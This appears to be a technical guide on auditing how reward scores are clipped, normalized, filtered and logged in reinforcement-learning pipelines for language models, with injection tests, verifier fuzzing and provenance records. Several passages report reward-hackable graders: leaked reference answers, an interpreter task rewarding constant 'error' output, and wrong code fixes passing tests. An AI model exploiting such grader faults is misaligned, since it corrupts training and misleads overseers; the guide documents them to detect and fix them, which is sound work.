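The first normalization doesn't affect training, because the trainer would get the same result by standardizing the raw scores itself. It does affect the logs, because the improvement appears in the server's scores but not in the trainer's.

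The result is worse if the server uses running statistics, as the manual's description of the flag suggests. Two responses in one group with the same raw score of 12 could then get different scores, such as 2.0 while the running mean is 8 and 1.5 after it has moved to 9. Training would then favor the first response over the second. The trainer can't undo this because it never receives the raw scores. Two training runs that shared such a server would also shift each other's scores.

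### What makes reading unreliable

In version 0.10.2, OpenRLHF renamed `--reward_clip_range` to `--reward.clip_range`, `--normalize_reward` to `--reward.normalize_enable` and `--dynamic_filtering_reward_range` to `--algo.dynamic_filtering_range`. The filter's new name no longer contains "reward", so a search for "reward" finds the clip and normalization flags but misses the filter. OpenRLHF removed the old names completely, which is safer because an old command now fails instead of running without its clip. Records of older runs still contain the old names, so comparing runs from before and after the change requires the conversion table on the reference page.

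Settings that affect the score are scattered across option groups. OpenRLHF puts the clip and the length penalties under `--reward`, the filter under `--algo`, the limit on new tokens under `--rollout`, and the limit on total length under `--data`. If nobody sets the limit on new tokens, OpenRLHF calculates one for each prompt by subtracting the prompt's length from the total limit. An export may then show `None` even though the run had a limit that varied by prompt.

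A setting can also appear in a run's records and have no effect. OpenRLHF deleted a flag called `--ptx_coef` because nobody had connected it to the trainer. The records of an older run could list a value for it, and a reader who relied on them would describe a step that never took place.

The most serious problem is a custom function that replaces the intended grader without raising an error. Ding describes how verl chooses a grader. If the configuration contains the path of a custom reward function, verl uses that function, even if the user has also enabled a reward model. If there is no path, verl uses the reward model when it is enabled and a default rule-based function when it isn't. This is useful because a reward model that grades in prose needs custom code to extract the score. But if a researcher copied the configuration of a maths run, enabled a conventional reward model and forgot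 to delete the old path, verl would keep grading with the maths function even though the configuration named the reward model.

The opposite mistake is also possible. The path goes in the `reward` section in Ding's version but at the top level in Barroyer's. If a configuration sets it only in the `reward` section, Barroyer's code finds no custom function and uses the default without a warning.

Barroyer's code can also use the wrong file. It loads a custom file once per process and stores it under a fixed name. If the same process later needs a function from a second file, the code searches the first file instead and uses the function with the right name if there is one. This could affect a program that grades training and test responses with different files. Each time, the code prints the name of the function and the file it came from, so this log line is better evidence of which file was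 used than the path in the configuration.

### How common pipeline faults are

Berriche and colleagues defined 15 kinds of fault and checked the eight cybersecurity benchmarks for each. They found faults in 34 of the 120 benchmark-fault combinations (28%), with at least two in every benchmark. The list of 15 came from faults in these same benchmarks, so the 28% isn't an estimate for benchmarks in general.

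Most of the 34 weren't score transformations. Twenty concerned the questions, the prompts or the generation settings. Seven concerned how the software extracted or graded answers. Only seven affected scores or averages after grading:

- Three benchmarks left unreadable answers out of the denominator. For one of them, SECURE, this is an inference from its published results, because it released no scoring code.
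- Two benchmarks measured the same severity task on scales that run in opposite directions.
- Two benchmarks gave percentages that looked comparable but had different denominators.

The effect of a fault doesn't depend on how common its type is, since the denominator alone moved Gemma-4's score by 99.8 points. Berriche and colleagues also reran all eight benchmarks with standardized settings, and nine of the ten models shifted by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. Score transformations don't explain all of this movement, because the rerun also changed the prompts and generation settings. On five of the eight benchmarks, these changes reordered the models more than the new extraction rules did.

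In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents across 147 environments, each a set of tasks with its own grader. Although they had audited the environments before training, they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run.

The 305 fixes cover every kind of fault, so they aren't a count of score transformations. The most widespread problem was leaked answers, with 60 environments returning some form of the reference answer to the model. One environment listed the hidden tests by name whenever a submission failed. Such leaks help a model earn a high raw score, which the score path then records correctly.

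Other faults were in the scoring formula. Some regression tasks, in which a model predicts numbers, rescaled the error so that a score of 0 corresponded to too large an error. For example, if an error of 10 scores 0 and no error scores 1, a trivial method that always predicts the average and has an error of 4 would score 0.6. In another environment, programs had to tell valid cryptographic test cases from invalid ones, and the grader multiplied the success rates on the two types. A program that always answered "valid" got 1 × 0 = 0, but one that guessed at random got about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Zarov and colleagues calculated that a random guesser would score about 12,200 in total, eight times as much as their partial reference solution.

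They found many of these faults in records of the run. Every one to three days, they checked between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions for scores that weren't finite numbers, sessions lost to errors and large clusters at one exact score. In one environment, the agents had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level program format, and 53 of 225 sessions scored exactly 28.74. A program that printed "error" for every input earned this score, because many of the tests expected an error. A cap on scores would produce the same kind of spike in a histogram. Reading the grader could distinguish the two explanations, since a cap would need a bound at 28.74 somewhere in the code.

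### An automated audit

Language models can do part of this reading. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool for benchmarks in which an agent carries out a task and a script checks the result. For each task, a language model looks for contradictions among the instructions, the reference solution, the evaluation script and the description of the software environment, all in a single call. The tool also runs some fixed checks in ordinary code. It reports each finding with a category, a severity, a confidence value and the lines that support it.

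One ScienceAgentBench task asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that describes molecules as text, but the evaluation script searched the list for a drug's ordinary name. An agent that followed the instructions would have failed. The benchmark's creators and nine subject experts had reviewed the task in several rounds. The creators confirmed 12 defects that BenchGuard identified in the benchmark.

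Those 12 don't show how many defects the tool missed, because the tool itself had found them. A better test used 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench, in which experts had independently corrected 24 separate issues. Five language models together found 20 of them (83.3%), and auditing all 50 tasks cost less than $15. The tool also reported problems the experts hadn't listed, but Tu and colleagues caution that their comparison can't show how many of these are real.

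Experts therefore still have to check the findings. BenchGuard labels a finding "Confirmed" when the language model gives it a confidence of at least 0.8, but no person has checked it at that stage, and the confidence scores aren't calibrated probabilities. Automated searches can raise many false alarms. Berriche and colleagues flagged questions where most models disagreed with the reference answer, and an automated check of 998 of these questions found 238 wrong reference answers and 653 false alarms. Their method differs from BenchGuard's, so these figures don't measure BenchGuard's accuracy.

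BenchGuard is also poorly suited to finding some score transformations, because it looks for contradictions within a task's own files. A constant such as AthenaBench's 7.7 could be missing from the paper without contradicting any of those files, and a clip in a training library is outside them.

### Checklist

| What to look for | Where | What counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Exact versions | Package list, commit, reward server, judge model | A missing version or an unsaved local edit |
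| Active defaults | Resolved configuration, flag definitions, `.get(` calls | A default that can change scores and isn't in the run's records |
| Bounds and squashing | `clip`, `clamp`, `min(`, `max(`, `tanh`, `sigmoid` | An unrecorded limit that raw scores can reach |
| Filters | `filter`, `mask`, comparisons with a score | Dropped samples that nobody counts |
| Error handlers | `try`, `except`, timeouts, retries | A failure that gets a score, or an error message that reaches the grader |
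| Missing scores | `nan`, `None`, `dropna`, divisors of averages | A denominator smaller than the number of samples |
| Rescaling | Trainer, reward server, results script | Unrecorded constants, or normalization in two places |
| Order of steps | Trace from the grader to the loss or table | An order that differs from the published one |
| Function in use | Custom path, startup log, saved copy of the file | A grader other than the one in the records |
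| Published method | Paper and manual, compared with the code | A step that the text omits or contradicts |

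## Synthetic-input tests

In a synthetic-input test, the tester sends chosen scores or responses through the score path and compares the recorded scores with the expected results. The test answers questions that reading code leaves open, such as what another company's scoring service does to its scores.

Score injection replaces the grader with a stub, a small function that returns a score the tester chooses. It exposes clips, range filters and rescaling, because these act on the number the grader returns. Response injection gives crafted answers to the real grader. It exposes parsing rules and fallback values, because these depend on the text of the answer.

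A thorough check needs both score injection and response injection. In Ding's sample judge function, the rule that turns an unreadable reply into a 0 is inside the function that a stub would replace, so score injection can't test it. *AVC-Reward* (2026), which trains a model to rate how well a video's sound and pictures agree, has a similar hidden rule. Its reward includes a format score from 0 to 1 and an accuracy score for the ratings, and the code sets the accuracy score to 0 if the format score is below 0.4. Only responses with good ratings and increasingly bad formatting would reveal this threshold. Response injection is a poor way to find a clip, because it's hard to write an answer that a reward model will score at exactly 10.1.

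### Score injection step by step

1. Choose one ordinary, finished response and use it throughout, so that length and format rules have the same effect each time. Give every injected sample an ID, so that a missing one is easy to identify.
2. Inject a ramp of scores that extends far beyond any plausible bound, for example from −1,000 to 1,000, with closer spacing near zero. Include values such as 3.7, which will show any rounding.
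3. Inject values on each suspected bound and just either side of it, such as 9.9, 10 and 10.1. For a range filter, the value on the bound shows whether the code uses `<` or `<=`.
4. Inject faults: a missing result, "not a number", positive and negative infinity, a number stored as text, a result that arrives after the time limit, and an exception (an error that interrupts the program).
5. Record each output, and whether the path recorded the sample, dropped it or crashed.

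In pseudocode, the test looks like this:

```
for case in ramp + near_bounds + faults:
    restore_saved_state()
    grader = stub(case)
    output, status = run_score_path(fixed_response)
    save(case, output, status, grader.calls)
plot output against case
```

The last saved value, the number of times the stub ran, shows whether the test called the intended function. If a misplaced path made verl use its default grader, the stub would never run and every injected score would produce the same output.

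Missing results are worth testing for because they're easy to produce by accident. A Python function that ends without a `return` statement returns `None`. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, Verma (2026) warns that the trainer silently scores `None` as 0. Verma recommends checking that the function returned a number and, during development, stopping the run if it didn't.

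The stub should raise both an ordinary error and a timeout error, since verl's simplest reward manager has a special rule for timeouts. The test also needs its own time limit, because a stub that never returns could hang the test.

The table shows results for a path that replaces any failed, late or non-finite grade with 0 and then clips grades to between −10 and 10.

| Stub returns | Recorded score | Interpretation |
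|---|---|---|
| −1,000, −100 or −10.1 | −10 | Floor at −10 |
| −10, −9.9, −3.7, 0, 3.7, 9.9 or 10 | Same as the input | No rescaling or rounding |
| 10.1, 100 or 1,000 | 10 | Cap at 10 |
| `None` or "not a number" | 0 | Fallback |
| Positive or negative infinity | 0 | The check for finite numbers comes before the clip |
| The text "8" | 0 | The path doesn't convert text to numbers |
| 8, after the time limit | 0 | Fallback |
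| Exception | 0 | Fallback |

Without the check for finite numbers, infinity would become 10, and the result for NaN ("not a number") would depend on how the clip is written. In Python, `min(max(x, -10), 10)` returns NaN, `min(10, max(-10, x))` returns −10 and `max(-10, min(10, x))` returns 10. All three clip ordinary numbers correctly, but the last would give a failed grade the highest possible score.

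A fallback value may also depend on the response. In *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026), which trains multimodal agents, missing prompt data gives a reward of 0, while a failed call to the reward model gives 0.1 multiplied by a format term and a length term. A valid score of 0 still goes through the normal calculation. If both terms were 1, an injected failure would return 0.1, which a tester could mistake for a constant. If the length term were 0.5 instead, the same failure would return 0.05, so it's worth injecting faults with several different responses.

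### Reading the input-output curve

If the path changes nothing, a plot of recorded score against injected score is a straight line through zero with a slope of 1.

| Shape | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Straight line with another slope or offset | Rescaling by fixed constants |
| Plateau at one end | Cap or floor |
| Gradual flattening | Squashing function or group rescaling |
| Staircase | Rounding, or sign clipping if there are only three levels |
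| Jump | A rule that applies above or below a threshold |
| Kink with no plateau | Different multipliers on either side |
| Missing points | Range filter |

The position of a plateau also shows the order of steps. Suppose a path subtracts 8, divides by 2 and has a cap at 10. If it clips first, the line flattens at an input of 10 and an output of 1. If it rescales first, the line flattens at an input of 28 and an output of 10. With a ramp that stopped at 20, the second plateau would not appear, and the path would appear to have no cap.

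### The cost of finding a bound and a fallback

A single injected score can reveal a plain cap. If the cap is 10, for example, a score of 200 comes out as 10. If a later step rescales the output, the scores level off at a value other than the cap, so more injections are needed. A binary search can then find the input at which the output levels off.

Suppose the cap lies between 0 and 200. The tester injects 100 and compares the output with the output for 200. If they match, the cap is at or below 100; otherwise, it is above 100. Each injection halves the interval, so after 11 steps its width is 200 / 2¹¹, or just under 0.1. For a cap at 10, the last three injections would be 9.77, 9.96 and 10.06, and the final interval would run from 9.96 to 10.06. Halving can also locate one end of a range filter if the tester checks whether each score is kept or dropped instead of comparing outputs. It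 assumes that the interval contains only one threshold, which is a good reason to run the ramp first.

A rare fallback is much harder to find. One injected exception reveals its value but not which responses trigger it or how often, and without knowing the trigger the tester has nothing to halve. The alternative is to send ordinary responses through the real grader and wait. If the fallback applies to a share p of them, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent responses is

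1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a transformation affects 0.5% of responses, a test with 598 responses has a 95% chance of including at least one affected response. With only 100 responses, the chance is 39%. As a rough rule, a 95% chance requires 3 / p responses, where p is the fraction of responses affected.

If a fallback never appears in n responses, the same formula gives a 95% upper limit on its true rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 0.5% for 600 responses. This limit is too low if the responses are related. *VeRA* (2026), which generates new maths problems from existing ones, reports an expert audit that found no errors in 209 generated variants. If the variants were independent, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1.4%. But many shared an answer program, and counting each of the 149 families once raises the limit to 2.0%.

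Several responses to one prompt can be even more closely related. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which checker failures had a correlation of 0.53 among eight responses to the same prompt, although prompt difficulty may explain part of this. If fallbacks were as strongly correlated, 600 responses in groups of eight would give only as much information as about 127 independent ones, by the usual statistical correction. Using one response to each of 600 prompts avoids most of the problem.

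### Running statistics, groups and distributed code

If the path normalizes with a running mean and standard deviation, each injected score changes the result for the next. Suppose these statistics come from 1,000 earlier scores with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. A raw score of 10 should come out as 1.0. But if the tester has just injected a score of 1,000, the mean rises to 8.99 and the standard deviation to 31.4, so the 10 comes out as 0.03.

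The pseudocode therefore restores the saved state before each case. The state includes the running count, mean and standard deviation, and any other value that the path updates. After the main test, the tester can inject the same score several times without restoring the state. If the output changes, the path depends on earlier inputs. A reward server keeps its own statistics, so the test needs a separate copy of the server to avoid disturbing a live training run.

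Group rescaling makes the output depend on the other responses to the prompt. The solution is to give those companions fixed scores and vary only one. With seven companions at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, injected scores of 10, 20 and 100 produce these group advantages:

| Injected score | Advantage without a cap | Advantage with a cap at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 20 | 2.49 | 1.93 |
| 100 | 2.64 | 1.93 |

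The advantage curve flattens even without a cap, because the advantage of one response in a group of eight can't exceed √7, or about 2.65. A tester should therefore compare the outputs with values calculated from the formula instead of looking only for a plateau. The other seven responses also need different scores from one another. If their scores were all equal, any higher score for the tested response would get an advantage of 2.65, and the cap wouldn't show in the curve.

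Some rules apply only in the distributed program that runs the real training. verl's time limit, for instance, works only in a program's main thread, so it could work in a small test script and do nothing during training. Verma describes a similar problem with environment variables, which are settings that a program reads from the system that starts it. Worker processes don't inherit the variables that a user sets in an interactive session, so a fix can work in that session and fail in the actual run.

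Other rules change as training proceeds. During training, Zarov and colleagues raised the limit on their agents' working time, so a test of the first step would have found a limit that later changed.

The most reliable test uses the real launch script, with the same software image, settings and number of workers, and replaces only the grader. It needs to run for only one training step, after which the tester discards the updated model. Repeating the test from a late checkpoint, with the step counter set to match, covers rules that start or change during the run. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), on training a production coding agent, followed a similar principle for its data-recording path. It checked the path end to end before entering any result, and any missing field had to stop the process with a specific reason.

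### Response injection

Response injection needs answers whose correct scores are known in advance. For a maths verifier, testers can make most of these by editing a reference answer. An answer rewritten in a different form should still score 1, and an answer with a different value should score 0.

| Crafted response | Expected score | Likely cause of a different score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer in the required format | 1 | Broken parser or wrong grader |
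| Same answer followed by a full stop | 1 | Overly strict parsing |
| 0.5 when the reference is 1/2 | 1, if the task allows decimals | Comparison of text instead of values |
| Right answer, then a different final answer | 0 | Parser takes the first answer |
| Empty response | 0 | Nonzero or random fallback |
| Answer that is wrong by one, at several sizes | 0 | Numerical tolerance |

The test in the last row revealed a hidden threshold. Xin tested four checkers with answers that were wrong by exactly one. One checker rejected all 1,081 of these when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. The checker allowed a relative error of 0.01%, and 10,001 differs from 10,000 by exactly that much. The average error rate across all sizes is 16%, which hides the sharp change at 10,000.

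Testing time limits inside a grader also requires crafted responses. Sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a program 3 seconds to pass its tests and returns 0.0 if it takes longer. A correct program that pauses for one second should score 1, and the same program with a five-second pause should score 0. If the grader uses an LLM judge, a tester can replace the judge's output with fixed replies such as "8", "8/10", "8.5" and "80" to test the parser without variation from the judge.

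The expected scores can be wrong. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), two people checked 200 test cases without seeing the original labels. Their final judgments differed from four of the labels and from four of the verifier's decisions. So when the verifier's decision differs from a label, the label may be wrong.

Labels written by language models can be much worse. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a model to write extra tests that would catch wrong fixes to software bugs, and 61.9% of the tests rejected the correct fix. Rajan also asked a model, without showing it the correct fix, to write wrong fixes that would pass the existing tests, and 31% of those that passed were the correct fix. A sensible first step is to run every test on the known correct answer and discard any test it fails.

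### Fuzzing verifiers before training

Fuzzing is a software-testing method that feeds a program many altered or malformed inputs to find faults. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to the verifiers used as rewards. The experiment covered simple arithmetic, calls to tools such as a calendar or email program, and short Python functions. For each task, Ray wrote a deliberately faulty verifier and a stricter one, then gave both the same altered answers.

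Some of the arithmetic answers gave contradictory results or lacked answer markers. The JSON tool calls had wrong tool names, wrong values or duplicate fields. Some Python programs returned the visible tests' expected results without doing the calculation, and others printed the expected text instead of returning it. Ray ran the comparison ten times with different random selections.

| Task | Wrong answers per run | Accepted by the faulty verifier | Accepted by the strict verifier |
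|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Python functions | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

These rates don't estimate how often real verifiers fail, because Ray planted the faults and designed the altered answers to trigger them. The zero rates likewise apply only to these cases. Adding the stricter checks one at a time is more informative because it shows which errors each one removes. For arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer reduced wrongly accepted answers from 100 to 28 out of 120. A check for contradictory answers then removed none, and stricter reading of numbers removed the remaining 28. The contradiction check might have removed some if Ray had added it first.

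Ray also tried some of the cases on existing software. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong arithmetic answers. All 10 gave the right value in a sentence instead of marking it as the final answer, so accepting them is an error only if the task requires the marker. A checker built on SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, accepted none of the 60 but could read only 76 of all 100 cases, while Math-Verify could read 90.

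A third program, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it failed to parse any of them. A score path with a fallback of 0 can likewise appear to catch every wrong input when it has parsed none.

A simple search that kept and altered high-scoring answers shows how such faults could affect training. With the faulty arithmetic verifier, the search reached an average reward of 0.97, although the strict verifier accepted only 15% of its answers. The search chose from fixed templates and didn't train a language model, so these figures don't show how large the problem is likely to be.

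### Paired tests in HERALD

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) test a reward in *HERALD* by changing one part of a response and comparing the rewards before and after. Their reward is for agents that search a collection of passages and cite the ones that support their answers. It combines correctness, citation quality, search costs and several penalties. The reward fails the test if a change makes the response worse but does not lower the reward.

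They made three kinds of change to existing responses:

- They deleted all the searches but kept the answer and citations.
- They replaced a citation with one to a passage that didn't exist.
- They replaced a citation with one to a real passage that the agent had never retrieved.

The reward fell after each of the first two changes on all 593 questions, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.50% by the formula given earlier. The third change succeeded on 4.3% of questions with the first replacement passage tried, and on 6.7% with the best of up to eight. An extra penalty of 1.2 for citing a passage that the agent hadn't retrieved reduced both figures to zero.

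Adding still more penalties brought the failures back, at a rate of 3.4% with the best replacement. In one example, the bad citation raised the original reward by 0.81, and the extra penalty of 1.2 turned this into a loss of 0.39. But the larger set also included a penalty of 0.8 for citing a passage not marked as relevant in the benchmark. The original response had this penalty and the altered one didn't, so the loss became a gain of 0.41. Checking each penalty separately would have missed this interaction. Liu and colleagues found which penalty was needed by testing all eight combinations of three penalties.

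They also trained a model with the extra penalty, which applied to only 18 of 58,368 training responses, spread over seven groups. Group rescaling cancelled the penalty completely in two of those groups. They attribute this to every response in a group having the penalty, since a shared change cancels. That can't explain both cases, because two groups of eight would account for 16 of the 18 responses and leave only two for the other five groups. Because shared changes cancel, a score-injection test should change one response and keep the others in its group fixed.

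Ray's fuzzing and HERALD are both designed mainly to find bad answers that a reward accepts. Neither work evaluates its method for finding hidden clips, filters or fallback values, but extending the methods to do so seems straightforward. Ray compares two verifiers, and the same approach could compare the deployed score path with one that has every optional step turned off. Any difference in output would come from one of those steps. HERALD's paired test could reveal a cap. With a cap of 10, raw scores of 11 and 14 would tie, which Liu and colleagues count as a failure. A pair with raw scores of 6 and 7 would pass despite the cap.

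### What a passed test covers

A passed test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Rajan audited 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, to measure how much the choice of inputs matters. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the wrong fixes, at least one passed the tests for 22.4% of the tasks. With the same instructions, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote wrong fixes that passed for an average of 57.8% of the tasks. The tests hadn't changed, so the first audit had missed more than half of the faults that the second found.

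A model's outputs also change during training, while the test inputs stay the same. Gupta and Joshi point out that most published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of answers. They cite a verifier that works without reference answers, whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger. That result comes from outside reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect during training is uncertain. They recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. A tester could check a score path with responses from several checkpoints, which might reveal a parser that fails only on the longer answers from a late checkpoint.

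The result also applies only to the software version and settings under test. Xin fixed the version of ANTLR4, a component that the checkers use to read formulas, because the checkers behave differently with different versions. Updating such a component could change scores even if the grader's code and configuration stayed the same. The test is therefore worth repeating after any change to the grader, its settings or the software it depends on, and the results belong with the run's other records. The injected-score test needs only a few dozen inputs, so a team could run it automatically at the start of every training job.

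## Logging raw scores and recording their provenance

An injection test shows how a score path treats chosen inputs. To find out what the path did to a particular response's score in a real run, a reader needs the raw score. The software has to save it as soon as the grader returns it, because some later steps are irreversible.

| Step | Result for raw scores of 10.4, 11.9 and 13.2 | Can a reader recover the raw scores? |
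|---|---|---|
| Subtract 8 and divide by 2 | 1.2, 1.95 and 2.6 | Yes, by multiplying by 2 and adding 8 |
| 10 × tanh(x / 10) | 7.8, 8.3 and 8.7 | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Cap at 10 | 10, 10 and 10 | No |
| Timeout with a fallback of 0 | 0, 0 and 0 | No |
| Range filter that drops scores above 10 | Nothing | No |

Regrading saved responses later is useful, but it doesn't fully replace saving the original scores. A judge that samples its replies may give a different score the second time, and somebody may have updated the reward server. A grading call that timed out on a busy cluster may finish on an idle machine.

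### What current tools log

TRL logs the average score as `objective/scores`, before subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the original model. It also logs the average of `objective/rlhf_reward`, which Hugging Face defines as the score minus this penalty. An average score of 8 and an average penalty of 0.5 would give 7.5. Comparing the two metrics shows whether a drop in reward came from the grader or from the penalty. Individual scores appear only in a table of sample completions.

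The two scores in Hugging Face's example table, 3.921875 and 6.84375, are exact multiples of 1/64 and 1/32, the gaps between neighbouring bfloat16 values at those sizes. The reward model therefore probably ran in bfloat16, so even a raw score can be rounded.

PSRL, another training library, makes a similar distinction. PSRL's *RLVR* lists `critic/score/mean` for raw correctness and `critic/rewards/mean` for the reward after shaping. The word "scores" doesn't mean the same thing in every library, though. In OpenRLHF, it refers to the values that the range filter tests.

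The example reward function in OpenRLHF's manual computes a reward for each response but puts only the batch average in `extra_logs`. The function receives every prompt, response and reference answer, so a user could add a few lines to it that write each raw score to a file.

The verifiers library, from the company Prime Intellect, can log a raw score alongside the transformed score used in training. In an example from Prime Intellect's *Environments*, one function measures how similar a response is to the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and has a weight of 0. A second function returns 1 if the similarity is above 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and has a weight of 1. The reward is the weighted sum, so only the second function affects training, but the library logs both scores. Two responses with similarities of 0.79 and 0.12 both get a reward of 0, but a reader can see from the log that the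 first nearly passed.

Prime Intellect has deprecated that version. Its replacement, which the company introduced in *verifiers v1* in July 2026, stores all the data from one attempt at a task in an object called a trace. According to Prime Intellect's *Overview*, a trace includes rewards, metrics and errors. The new version should therefore allow the same split, with the continuous score as a metric and the thresholded score as the reward. Keeping errors in the same object also helps distinguish a grading failure from a real score of 0.

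EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, keeps model responses from before and after filtering. A filter is any step that processes a response before scoring, such as extracting the answer. lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters* explains that the original responses stay in a field called `resps`, and lm-evaluation-harness' *lm_eval.filters* shows the processed ones going into `filtered_resps`. Both fields are held in memory while the program runs, so a team also has to save them to disk.

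One set of responses can go through several of these pipelines. In the manual's example, a model answers each GSM8K question 64 times. One pipeline scores the first answer, another scores the most common answer among the first 8, and a third scores the most common among all 64. Each pipeline gets its own row in the results table. Since all three draw on the same set of responses, any difference between the rows comes from the processing.

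Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records changes that people make after scoring. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes `edit_score`, a function that changes a sample's score, recalculates the averages and adds the edit to the sample's history. The history keeps the original value and every later one, and each edit can include an author and a reason. But the original value is whatever the scorer returned, so if the scorer caps scores at 10, the history records 10 for a sample that would have scored 13.2.

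Users of Stable-Baselines3, a library for general reinforcement learning, often add wrappers, layers of code around an environment that can change the rewards passing through them. One wrapper, Monitor, records the rewards that reach it. If the environment has no Monitor, the library's evaluation code (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.evaluation*) warns that other wrappers may have modified the reported rewards.

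That code checks whether a Monitor is present but not whether it is inside or outside other wrappers. If a wrapper had done the sign clipping in the earlier forum case, a Monitor inside that wrapper would have recorded a total of 27 and one outside it would have recorded 3, and the warning would not have appeared in either case.

### Individual scores

Several of these tools log only averages, which can't reveal a point mass. In the earlier example, the capped scores had a mean of 7.83 and a standard deviation of 1.73. An uncapped normal distribution could have the same mean and standard deviation, but about 10% of its scores would be above 10 and hardly any would be exactly 10.

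A team that can't keep every score could log the most common score in each batch and its share of the batch. In the capped example, these would be 10 and about 16%. Without a cap, the share would be a few percent at most, even after rounding to bfloat16. The software should calculate both numbers before any rescaling by batch statistics, because rescaling would shift the capped scores to a different value from step to step.

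### A provenance record

A provenance record stores how one response got its score. The table proposes fields for this record and fills them in for an invented response from a maths run. In this example, the grader took too long, and the response was long enough to lose half a point under DAPO's length penalty.

| Field | Contents | Entry for the timed-out response |
|---|---|---|
| Run and step | Which run, and when in the run | `math-014`, step 75 |
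| Sample ID | The prompt or question | `prompt-0412` |
| Response ID | Which response to that prompt, and a hash of its text | 6 of 8, `7be1…` |
| Grader | File, model or service | `math_reward.py` |
| Grader version | Commit, local edits and versions of key components | `4f2c9e1`, no local edits |
| Raw score | The number exactly as the grader returned it | Empty |
| Status | Graded, failed, timed out or skipped | Timed out after 30 seconds, no retries |
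| Steps | Every step in order, with its parameters and output | 1. Fallback of 0: 0<br>2. Length penalty for 18,432 tokens (maximum 20,480, buffer 4,096): −0.5<br>3. Clip from −10 to 10: −0.5 |
| Recorded score | The number used or published, or "dropped" | −0.5 |
| Configuration hash | Fingerprint of the resolved configuration | `c03d…` |

If wrong answers score 0 in this run, a wrong answer of the same length would also end up at −0.5. The empty raw score and the status distinguish the two cases. Recording a raw score of 0 would erase the difference, so the field must stay empty when the grader returned nothing.

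"Skipped" covers responses that never reached the grader, such as cut-off responses that get a preset penalty instead. A sample removed by a range filter still needs a record, with the filter as its last step. If training and the dashboard use separate copies of the score, each copy needs its own list of steps and its own recorded score.

A grader can also return "not a number" or infinity. The record should keep these values, but UK AISI warns that the standard JSON readers in web browsers can't handle them. Saving them as text would avoid the problem.

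A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and two different files will practically never have the same one. Matching hashes therefore show that two runs used the same configuration. The team also has to keep the file, because nobody can work out the settings from a hash.

Inspect's log format already has many of the run-level fields. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the code's commit, a flag for uncommitted changes, the package versions, and the scorers with their arguments. It stores the task's arguments twice, once with all defaults included and once with only the arguments the user passed, so unstated defaults are easy to find. It also counts the samples with and without a score for each scorer.

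The format also logs changes to settings during a run, with the author and time of each. Because settings can change partway through, as they did for Zarov and colleagues, the hash in a record should refer to the configuration in force when the grader ran. The format has no standard field for the ordered steps between the raw and recorded scores.

The code has to log raw scores before transforming them. A reward server that normalizes its scores, for instance, must log the raw ones itself.

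### The replay check

The replay check recalculates each recorded score from its raw score and the listed steps. Any mismatch counts as an unlisted transformation until somebody finds another cause, such as a wrong parameter.

```
for record in log:
    score = record.raw_score
    for step in record.steps:
        score = apply(step, score)
    if not same(score, record.recorded_score):
        report(record)
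compare number of records with number of responses
```

For the timed-out response, the replay starts with an empty score, which the fallback turns into 0. The length penalty lowers it to −0.5 and the clip doesn't change it, so the replay matches. If the record had omitted the length penalty, the replay would give 0 instead of −0.5. Across the whole run, these mismatches would appear only in responses longer than 16,384 tokens, which would suggest a length rule.

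The code for `apply` should implement each step from its written description and not reuse the trainer's functions. Otherwise, the replay would repeat any behavior the description omits, and the two scores would match.

The comparison in `same` can also miss NaN values if it is written as `abs(a - b) > 0.001`, which is false in Python when either number is NaN. Writing it as `not abs(a - b) <= 0.001` catches them.

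Rounding needs its own entry in the list of steps. Bfloat16 stores 13.2 as 13.1875, which a strict comparison would report as a mismatch. A tolerance of 0.03 would hide the rounding, but it would also hide a length penalty of 0.01, and a penalty that small can be enough to produce a large negative advantage.

Replay covers every response in a run, but it reveals an unlisted cap only if some raw score exceeded the cap. Injection tests complement replay by covering scores that the run never produced.

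### Replay with batch and running statistics

Suppose a step rescales each score by subtracting the batch mean c and dividing by the batch standard deviation k. Saving c and k with each score is the simplest way to make this step replayable. Replaying it checks the arithmetic but not c and k themselves, so a second check should recalculate them from the raw scores. If the saved mean is 7.83 but the raw scores average 8, some step changed the scores before the software calculated the mean.

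The second check needs every score that contributed to the statistics, including the scores of samples the software later dropped. In the earlier dynamic sampling example, a replay that used only the surviving samples would subtract 0.82, while the run might have subtracted 0.90.

The record must also show which scores the software pooled. For example, with eight worker processes, each might use the mean of its own share of the batch. For the group advantage, the record must include the group's ID, the small constant added to the standard deviation, and whether the code divides by G or G − 1.

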